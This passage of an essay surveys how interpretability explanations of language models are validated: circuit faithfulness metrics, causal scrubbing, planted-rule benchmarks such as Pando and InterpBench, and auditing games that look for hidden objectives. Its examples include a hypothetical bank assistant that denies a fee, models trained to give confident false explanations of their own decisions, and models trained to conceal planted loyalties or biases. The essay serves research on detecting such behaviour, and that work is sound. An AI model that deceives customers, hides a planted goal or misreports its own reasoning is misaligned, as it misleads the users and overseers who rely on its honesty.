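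Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, an inquiry starts from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct that position. The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* takes Chang to mean that agreement between different methods is what justifies a measurement, while NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* attribute to him the weaker view that agreement accounts for progress rather than justification. The weaker view is safer for explanations of models, because an explainer trained on another method's output will agree with that method even when both are wrong.

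Li and colleagues' results look like a small example of epistemic iteration. They trained an explainer on flawed labels, and its descriptions then predicted real activations slightly better than the labels did. This was possible because the activations did not depend on the labels. Regnault's comparison had the same advantage because the mercury thermometers could give different readings, which they did.

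A loop is therefore harmless if it leads to a risky prediction about behaviour that played no part in producing the explanation. A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. Suppose the engineer has used answers about the savings account to find a feature that seems to carry the effect of the sales instruction. The engineer could then write down a prediction that, with the sales instruction in place, the assistant will describe a mortgage without mentioning its early repayment charge. The engineer would also predict that suppressing the feature will make the assistant mention the charge, but that suppressing a random feature of similar strength will not. No answers about mortgages were used to choose the feature, set a label or train a method. If the prediction comes true, it doesn't matter whether the idea came from a flawed probe or from a paper the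 agent had memorised.

Suppose the engineer gives the explanation an even chance of being right, and the prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the explanation is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Success then raises the probability that the explanation is right to 90%. Predicting only that the assistant will leave out the mortgage charge would be much safer, because that might happen 80% of the time even if the feature had nothing to do with it. Success would then raise the probability to just 53%.

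Even a risky prediction that comes true doesn't rule out other explanations that predict the same thing. If the explanation is about what the assistant believes, it may be hard to find any behaviour that tests it without already assuming what those beliefs are.

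## If an explanation reproduces the behaviour, is it the right one?

Researchers usually check a circuit by testing whether it is sufficient for the behaviour. The engineer would overwrite every unit except the handful that the colleague proposed and see whether the assistant still denies the fee. If it does, the circuit can produce the denial. That doesn't show that the model normally uses this circuit, because other circuits might also be able to produce the denial.

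### How researchers score a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, place the surviving behaviour on a scale between a fully ablated model and an intact one:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is a value of the same metric, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. The metric in MIB is the difference between two logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. Suppose the bank's full model scores "no" 4 points above "yes", and the empty model scores "no" 1 point below "yes". If the circuit alone scores "no" 3 points above "yes", its faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

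The result depends on the metric. A weaker circuit that puts "no" only 0.2 points ahead has a faithfulness of 0.24. If the engineer counted answers instead of comparing logits, the same circuit would get a perfect score of 1, because "no" is still ahead.

A circuit can also score above 1 if the components outside it normally suppress the behaviour. Some researchers want circuits that perform the task well, while others want circuits that match the model, so Mueller and colleagues report two summary figures. They score circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. A score of 1.3 improves the first figure, the area under the curve, but worsens the second, the area between the curve and 1.

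The ablated components also need replacement values. Setting them to zero deletes everything they carry, including any signal that the question is yes-or-no. Resampling instead copies their values from a run on a different prompt. If that prompt differs only in lacking the sales instruction, resampling deletes only the instruction's effect. Units that detect yes-or-no questions would therefore belong in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

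Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. Their main case was GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, to a median well over 100% in one version. Ablating at every word position, and not just those outside the circuit, lowered it. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.

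Even the order of averaging affected the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 67%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

Later work has standardised some of these choices and found further problems. MIB fixes which alternative prompt supplies the replacement values for each example. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits defined as sets of connections. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

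The circuit a search finds also depends on the set of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes searches on mixtures of two tasks. A circuit from a search on sequence completion alone scored below zero on indirect objects, but a circuit from a half-and-half mixture scored 0.63 on both. A good score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism rather than two combined. Not every mixture produced a circuit that scored well on both tasks. One circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on the other task.

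### Two units that carry the same answer

Suppose that units A and B in the bank's model both switch on when the prompt contains the sales instruction, and that the assistant denies the fee if at least one of them is on. The engineer keeps A and gives every other unit its value from a prompt without the instruction. This turns B off, but A stays on, so the assistant still denies the fee and A alone has a faithfulness of 1. By the same reasoning, B alone scores 1, and so do A and B together. All three circuits pass, and preferring the smallest would rule out the only complete one, which contains both units.

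Removing units one at a time is also misleading. If the engineer switches off either A or B in the full model, the other keeps the denial going. Each unit therefore looks unnecessary, even though the denial stops when both are off.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-2. With everything else set to zero, three connections were enough for the model to favour the correct indirect object 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. These connections lie on a single path, unlike the parallel routes A and B, but removing them one at a time would mislead an engineer just as badly.

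### Stricter tests

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a test that starts from a precise hypothesis about what each component represents and which components don't matter. Such a hypothesis implies that many activations are interchangeable. Suppose the input is three numbers. According to the hypothesis, one component checks whether the first number is above 3, another checks the second number, and the model answers yes if either number is above 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), replacing the first component's activation with its activation from (8, 0, 4) should then leave the answer unchanged, since 5 and 8 are both above 3. A component that supposedly doesn't matter can take its activation from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps together, working back from the output, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

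This test can expose the incomplete circuits in the bank's model. Suppose half the prompts contain the sales instruction. Under the explanation that only A matters, B can take its value from any prompt. On a prompt without the instruction, B will then be on half the time, and when it is, the assistant will deny a fee it would normally have mentioned.

An interchange intervention also swaps activations, but tests whether the output changes in the way a proposed algorithm predicts. If A alone carries the sales instruction, copying A's value from a prompt without the instruction into a prompt with it should make the assistant mention the fee. The assistant still denies it, because B is on. Copying in the other direction does have the predicted effect, so half the predictions are right:

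| Explanation | Usual faithfulness score | Behaviour preserved under causal scrubbing | Correct predictions in interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| B alone | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| A and B together | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Results on trained models are less clear-cut. Redwood Research tested explanations of a small model that judges whether parentheses are balanced. One explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance, and another, which described a different component in detail, recovered 84%. Combining the details of both lowered the figure to 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, which gives it more ways to fail, so a vague one can easily outscore it. One of the method's developers later admitted not knowing what such percentages mean.

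The percentages can also rise as researchers refine a hypothesis. For a model that continues repeated sequences of words, the first hypothesis recovered 35% of performance and a revised one recovered 86%. This is useful progress, but repeatedly revising a hypothesis against the same score risks fitting it to the data used for scoring.

Some false hypotheses get a perfect score from causal scrubbing. If every prompt with the sales instruction is long and every prompt without it is short, the hypothesis that A and B detect long prompts permits exactly the same swaps as the true one. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a less obvious example. A model is supposed to output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but it always outputs the first bit, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. Causal scrubbing then keeps the second bit and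 chooses the first at random, which gives every input an even chance of a wrong answer. The average error is still one half, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Comparing the errors on each input would show that the hypothesis is wrong.

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both judge an explanation by the model's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also compare the intermediate steps directly. They divide the model and the explanation into the same number of steps, and the researcher has to supply two translations, one from activations into the explanation's terms and one back again. Four axioms then have to hold on nearly all inputs:

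| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The model's translated activations after each step, and the values the explanation reaches by working from the input |
| Component equivalence | The model's translated activations after each step, and the values the explanation reaches by carrying out only that step, starting from the model's previous activations |
| Prefix replaceability | The model's output before and after the explanation takes over all the steps up to a given point |
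| Component replaceability | The model's output before and after the explanation takes over a single step |

The two equivalence axioms rule out explanations that reach the right output through steps the model doesn't take. Suppose the colleague claims the assistant first retrieves the fee and then decides to leave it out. If the translated activations at the first step didn't contain the correct fee, the explanation would fail even if it predicted every denial.

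The prefix axioms catch errors that build up across steps. If each of ten steps goes wrong independently on 5% of inputs, each step is 95% accurate by itself, but all ten are right on only about 60% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues consider the four axioms necessary but say they may not always be sufficient.

### How many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for every explanation that passed their tests, using networks small enough to allow this. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two acceptable combinations.

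They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations, or ways of assigning operations such as AND and OR to its neurons that were consistent with their activations. They also worked in the reverse order, first proposing two algorithms and then looking for them in the network. Both algorithms passed the interchange interventions perfectly, and one or the other fitted in a total of 159 places.

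XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong interpretation has few chances to fail. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations that passed. But when Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the networks, the larger ones had more explanations, and no network had a unique circuit interpretation. Preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow the choice to one either.

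Another weakness of interchange interventions is that their results depend on how the network's activations are mapped to the proposed algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which are built from weighted sums. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. If the network can produce every output, the map can also find activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. A perfect match can therefore come from computation in the map rather than in the network.

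In practice too, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for identifying indirect objects in 100% of interchange interventions when the maps were flexible, even though the models couldn't do the task. Linear maps avoid this problem, but they may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that some networks store information this way.

Training still made a difference, because later in training simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A sensible control would therefore be to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for probes. The four axioms probably need a similar control, since they don't limit how complicated the translations can be.

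Larger models also have many circuits that reproduce a behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues found two in GPT-2 that chose the right indirect object every time when everything else in the model was set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. They call this close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Removing either circuit cut the full model's accuracy to about 46%, so each also looked necessary. The search that found these circuits penalised overlap, but twenty searches without the penalty produced circuits with only 20 connections common to all.

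Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several distinct mechanisms for the task, but work by Makou and colleagues suggests a different interpretation. They extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of small open language models, for a copying task in which the model has to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. Circuits extracted with rare words had different connections from those extracted with common words, which could easily look like evidence of two mechanisms.

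However, the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others, and swapping activations between groups had little effect. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating a search with words of the same frequency also produced different connections, so much of the variation seems to come from the search itself. The tests could detect a real difference, because they separated two rules that Makou and colleagues had trained small models to use.

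Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that they compute different things. Some of the variation between circuits found in GPT-2 may also arise because the search target was easy to meet. In another experiment by Chen, Jin and colleagues, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6% when the search only required them to favour the right name, and 34% when it required them to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

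A circuit found by a single search may omit connections the model uses and include some it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

### Information a component carries and information the model uses

A description of a component can be accurate and still fail to explain the model's behaviour. For example, a neuron might respond reliably to years even though the model doesn't rely on it to answer questions about dates.

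Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested for both encoding and use in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Their results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Other researchers had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons and to score how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

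They first observed when the neurons activated. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the examples that fitted its description, and only 50% of the examples it responded to fitted that description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

The original scores had missed such errors because each was based on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages mentions it is only about 0.5%, so the wrong description would nearly always get a high score.

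Huang and colleagues tested whether the model used the neurons by applying interchange interventions to tasks it could already do, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with its value for a different input. If the model relied on that neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to match the other input. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles described.

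A model may use a neuron even if changing that neuron alone doesn't affect the output. In the bank's model, copying a new value into neuron A has no effect on the output for a prompt with the sales instruction, even though the model uses A, because B carries the same information. To distinguish an unused neuron from one with a backup, researchers have to change several neurons together.

More recent work often describes features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, but it still relies partly on the same kind of score. The simulator score that Li and colleagues used in 2026, for example, measures only what a feature encodes. MIB separately tests whether the model uses a feature, through interchange interventions. On those tests, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons, and a method that used the proposed variable to train its features did best.

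### When several explanations will do

Other circuits pass the same tests, so the colleague cannot justifiably claim to have found the mechanism behind the denial. The colleague's circuit may still be the right one, but passing the tests is no reason to prefer it to the others.

Méloux and colleagues note that a more pragmatic researcher might ask only for an explanation that predicts or controls behaviour. They compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Some explanations don't compete with each other. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that took a network reading a sentence word by word and described it as a machine moving between a small number of states. That description could be true alongside a circuit that shows how the network moves from one state to the next.

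The causal scrubbing developer who was unsure about the method's percentages now considers faithful explanations of realistic models infeasible, and recommends judging methods that use model internals by how well they perform on practical tasks.

The pragmatic standard can also be hard to meet. The explanation that A alone causes the denial correctly predicts the assistant's answers as long as A and B respond to the same prompts. But an engineer who switches off A to fix the assistant will find that its answers don't change.

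The prediction can also fail on new prompts. Suppose A responds to the word "promote" and B to any mention of a sales target. The original instruction contained both, but the bank now rewrites it to mention only the target. An engineer who believes that A alone matters will expect the assistant to mention the fee, but B still responds, so the assistant will deny that there is one. Two implementations may agree on every test input and differ on others, which is why *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes an interpretation as "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

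The engineer can reduce this risk without finding every possible explanation. It would help to take a few that pass, look for prompts on which their predictions differ, and run those prompts. Here, the rewritten instruction would rule out A alone. If no realistic prompt separates the remaining explanations, and they also agree about which units to switch off, the bank can probably use any of them, though a researcher who wants to know how the model works would still have to choose between them.

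## Can a deliberately planted rule serve as the standard?

Choosing between explanations that pass the same tests would be easier if the engineer already knew how the model worked. One way to know is to plant a rule in it. The engineer could train a copy of the bank's assistant to deny that there is a fee whenever the customer's balance is $10,000 or more, and to mention the fee otherwise. A method that reads the copy's internals should then show that the balance decides the answer. If the method finds nothing, it has failed. The engineer couldn't conclude that if the behaviour had arisen by itself, because there might have been nothing to find.

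This training fixes only a behaviour. Researchers can also fix the function a system computes, or go further and fix the mechanism, meaning which component carries out which step.

### Planting a mechanism

A tool called Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its users know what every component does because the program determines it. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, which makes them a poor test of methods intended for trained networks.

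They instead trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects. The training used interchange interventions. The researchers swapped activations in the transformer, made the matching swap in the reference program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. This pushes each chosen component towards its assigned function.

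Training a network so that swapping the assigned unit's activation has the predicted effect doesn't stop other components from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one unit is assigned the whole calculation, but the network has two more units that add x and −x to the output. Their contributions cancel, so the network is always right, and swapping the assigned unit's activation always has the predicted effect. But swapping the activation of the unit that adds x changes the output, even though that unit isn't in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped activations outside the circuit. They trained the models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example.

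Even then, setting components outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) changed the output. A component that adds the same number on every input would have this effect, because swapping its values between inputs leaves that number in place. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Tests on known circuits revealed a difference between two search methods. ACDC intervenes on connections to see which ones matter. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep by using gradients, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes. When earlier researchers scored both methods against circuits found by hand, the results were about even. On 16 InterpBench models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

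The way Gupta and colleagues made the models may have favoured ACDC. The models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores, and this would handicap methods that rely on gradients. ACDC also looks for circuits by intervening on activations, which is how the training defined them, so the test partly resembles ACDC itself. However, a more careful gradient method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did about as well as ACDC.

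### Planting a function

FIND, a 2023 benchmark for tools that describe neurons automatically, specifies a function but not a mechanism. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, the tool submits inputs to a function, receives the outputs and has to describe what the function does. This tests whether the tool can design and interpret experiments, but it can't test claims about internals, because the same description would be correct for any network that computes the function.

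Researchers can also train a network on synthetic data in which they control the effect of each feature. In one experiment, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues generated about four million examples with three features between 0 and 1. The correct label was yes if

0.5 × sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 × sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 don't settle how important each feature is, because the network may have learned something slightly different and a feature's effect depends on its current value. The researchers therefore lowered each feature by one step of 0.01 and took the change in the network's output as that feature's true importance for that example.

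Which feature matters more depends on the size of the step. Suppose x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5. The sine curve is flat at its peak, so lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering x₂ by one step reduces it by 0.0028, about 45 times as much. Setting each feature to zero reverses the order, reducing the sum by 0.5 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂. Someone who knows the formula still has to choose which comparison should count as importance.

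Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored six explanation methods by their similarity to the one-step standard, where 1 is a perfect match. The plain gradient scored 0.98, the next best method 0.78, and the other four between 0.56 and 0.64. But the gradient is the effect of a very small step, so it is nearly the same measurement as the standard. The four lowest-scoring methods compared the features with a baseline of zero, and might have scored much higher against a standard that used the same baseline.

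### Rules hidden in a language model

*Pando*, released in 2026, plants rules in models closer to the ones people use. It fine-tunes Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by training it further on a narrow set of examples. Each fine-tuned model reads a description with ten fields, such as a car's brand, year and price, and answers yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. A tree of depth 1 applies one test, such as whether the car dates from 2010 or earlier. A tree of depth 4 applies four tests in a row, each to a different field, and the earlier results determine which test comes next.

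The researchers trained 720 models, 20 for each combination of four tree depths, three scenarios and three kinds of self-explanation. The scenarios were buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy. Each model learned its own random decision tree from 100,000 examples. The researchers kept a model only if it followed its tree on more than 95% of 2,000 held-out cases.

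In each test of an interpretability tool, an agent received ten inputs with the model's decisions, along with the tool's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 used this material to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The score was the share of predictions that matched the model's decisions. A baseline agent followed the same steps without the tool's output.

### Why the models have to explain themselves

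Suppose the engineer asks the copy of the bank's assistant why it denied the fee, and it replies that the balance is over $10,000. If a tool that reads the internals also points to the balance, the engineer learns nothing new from it. *Pando* calls this problem the elicitation confounder, where a white-box tool can appear to reveal something about a model's internals when the same information was available by prompting.

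The benchmark therefore controls how the models explain their answers. One group learned to follow each answer with the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another learned to give a confident false reason, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. A third group learned only to answer yes or no. To collect the explanations, the researchers started each model's reply with its decision and the word "because", then let it generate ten more tokens.

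*Pando* also proves a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples with their decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, together with X. Then:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. The gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half this amount. If the output adds no information, the gain is zero, however informative the output would have been to someone who hadn't heard the explanation.

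The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always names the likelier answer. A tool can improve on it only by changing the probability of yes, and the gain can't exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change in terms of the mutual information.

For example, suppose the other evidence leaves a 60% chance of yes, and the tool's output moves this to 80% half the time and to 40% the other half. Without the tool, the best guess is always yes, which is right 60% of the time. With the tool, the best guess is yes at 80% and no at 40%, which is right 70% of the time on average. Accuracy rises by 10 points, and the probability changes by an average of 20 points. The mutual information is about 0.086 (using natural logarithms), so the limit is about 21 points.

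The limit applies to the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not. A tool could therefore raise the agent's score without adding information, by drawing attention to a pattern already visible in the ten examples.

### What the tools found

Two of the tools use gradients. Plain gradient attribution scores each field by how strongly a tiny change to it would shift the model between yes and no, and RelP (relevance patching) is a refinement of this. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the network stopped there, and another tool compares activations with the model's representations of individual words. The remaining tools list features from sparse autoencoders or trace a circuit of such features from input to output. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

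| What the agent received besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity to words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
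| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |

When the models' explanations of their own behaviour were true, reading them worked better than any white-box tool. When the explanations were false or absent, the two gradient methods beat the baseline by roughly 3 to 5 points. None of the other white-box tools beat the baseline by more than half a point in any condition. Each average has a 90% interval of about ±2 points, but comparisons between the agents are probably more precise because they all worked on the same models and examples.

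A simpler method did about as well as gradient attribution without looking inside the model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and lets the rest vote on each new input. It scored 77.1% with no explanation, 76.3% with true ones and 78.5% with false ones, where it was only 0.2 points behind RelP. The method has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a tree. Still, an agent could have made most of the gain from gradient attribution by using the ten examples better.

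The fields the agents named are the stronger evidence that gradients reveal something about the internals. *Pando* scores the choice of fields with F1. In models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, the tree vote 68.0% and the baseline 61.6%.

The researchers also tested the tools' raw scores, without an agent, on 80 of the car models. For each field, they measured how well a tool's score separated models whose rule used the field from models whose rule did not. Both gradient methods had an AUROC above 0.79 for every field, while the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder features were at chance, about 0.50. The field's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in logit lens scores, and whether the rule used the field accounted for about 2%. So GPT-5.1 misreading the output was not the only reason for the weak results from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder.

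Accuracy fell sharply as the trees grew. A tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them, so an agent that correctly names all four fields may still not know the decision at the rest. At this depth every tool scored between 57% and 61%, and copying the decision of the most similar example scored 59%. But with only three examples per model, RelP's lead over the baseline grew to about 10 points, averaged over all depths.

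An agent's accuracy on the same model can vary greatly between runs. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the RelP agent five times on a model of depth 3. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and nearly every run produced a different rule. On a model of depth 1, all five runs were perfect. Even if every model varied as much as the depth-3 model, averaging over the 240 models in each column of the table would reduce the error to about one percentage point. However, researchers would need to repeat the run to get a reliable score for a single model.

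### The rule and the network can differ

A planted behaviour doesn't reveal how the network produces it. The copy of the bank's assistant might compare the balance with $10,000, or it might only detect a five-digit number. Both methods give the same answer for every balance from $1,000 to $99,999 written in digits, but they would give different answers for "twelve thousand dollars". An explanation that the network detects five-digit numbers could therefore be correct and still score lower against the planted rule.

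*Pando*'s scores cover only what the model decides and which fields affect the decision. It does not claim that its models contain decision trees. To confirm the relevant fields, the researchers replaced each field's value 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the model's output changed more than 1% of the time. This recovered the fields in the planted trees. Testing whether a particular layer checks the car's price would require a planted mechanism, as in InterpBench, or a separate intervention.

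The model may also break the planted rule. If it follows the rule 95% of the time, an explanation that correctly predicted every decision would score only 95% against the rule. *Pando* avoids this problem by scoring predictions against the model's own decisions. But the 95% figure applies only to inputs like those in the held-out set, and nobody knows what rule the model follows on very different ones.

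### Auditing games

In an auditing game, some researchers plant a behaviour in a model and others try to discover what it is. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game in which teams uncovered a model's hidden objective of pleasing reward models, which score answers during training. The teams used features from a sparse autoencoder, among other techniques.

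*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and tested it on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, by training on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. The models often disclosed the planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods.

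The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which had another language model write many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

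*Pando* criticises this design because it doesn't limit the number of questions or control what the models say about themselves. The design therefore can't show whether a tool succeeded because of information in the internals or because of better prompting. That matters less for a bank that only wants to find the behaviour, since it can use whichever tool works.

The ranking also depends on which behaviours the researchers chose. Giving the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, raised its successes on excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64. The same transcripts lowered its successes on a behaviour concerning animal welfare from 60 to 37. A different set of 14 behaviours could well have ranked the tools differently.

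A tool can score low even when it produces relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found this with some tools and describe it as a tool-to-agent gap. The agent used the tools too little, couldn't pick out the evidence from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rate measures sensitivity but not specificity. The bank's engineer doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and an agent that always lists ten suspicions would flag every model. To measure false alarms, the engineer could train another copy of the assistant on the same conversations, but with fee answers that don't depend on the balance. If a tool still reported that they did, it would be detecting the topic of the training data rather than the rule.

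### The same behaviour, planted differently

If planted behaviours are a sound standard, a tool's score shouldn't depend much on how researchers planted them. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless habits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines in any military context. They planted each habit in two small models using seven training recipes, with additional data for some, and produced 61 models in total. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

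The tools' scores still varied widely. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its accuracy often differed greatly between training recipes for the same habit, and the easiest recipe for one habit wasn't always the easiest for another. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the cake-baking models, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain these gaps.

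In one recipe, the researchers imitated how a habit might arise in practice by working it into the data for one of the original training stages of the model OLMo 2, instead of adding it after training had finished. Activation oracles and steering usually had their lowest or second-lowest scores with this recipe. The oracles also did badly on distilled models, which learned the habit from the outputs of a model that already had it. They identified the habit in 16.3% of attempts on distilled models, compared with 41.1% on the others.

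Narrow fine-tuning may make some planted behaviours easier to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and the original often reveals the subject of the training. Szablewski and colleagues describe how amplifying this difference while the model writes can bring out the planted behaviour. A behaviour learned gradually from varied data might leave no such trace, just as invented hallucinations can have a style that natural ones lack.

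The earlier paper found that mixing unrelated text into the training data made the behaviour harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm this as a general rule. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

Wang and colleagues found hardly any such trace in the *Pando* models, but the models wrote noticeably worse replies in ordinary chat, especially the models with deeper trees. A judge model could also distinguish their reasoning on school mathematics problems from the original Gemma's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

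The researchers then retrained 80 of the models using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept the same rules and 95% threshold. Chat quality largely recovered, and the judge could identify the models' reasoning only 53% to 58% of the time.

They also tested whether the repairs affected what the tools could find. For the logit lens, changes in four measures of model quality accounted for 25% of the variation in how its accuracy changed, beyond any effect of tree depth. The figure was 1% for the baseline agent, which had only the ten examples, so the logit lens result probably isn't just due to some rules being easier to guess. This is still a correlation, and there was no clear link for most of the other tools.

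A planted behaviour wasn't always easier to read when training preserved more of the original model. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to give biased medical answers based on a patient's race, gender or age. For the race bias, a tool similar to the logit lens recovered more about the bias from models that kept more of their medical accuracy. For the gender bias, it recovered less from models that kept more of their chat quality. No simple correction for damage would therefore work for both.

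Lower scores for a tool don't prove that a training recipe is more realistic, either. A distilled model's habit may be harder to detect than an ordinary fine-tuned model's, but nobody knows how hard natural habits are to detect. With planted standards in general, researchers can't be sure what a realistically trained model learned, but forcing it to learn a particular mechanism makes the training less realistic.

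### What a tool's failure or success means

The main argument for planted rules is that a tool's failure in an easy case is informative. *Pando* presents its models as a favourable setting, in which the prompt names the fields and each rule uses at most four of them. A tool that can't identify which fields a rule uses there is unlikely to uncover a subtle objective in a much larger model. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about their small transformers, each of which performs a single task.

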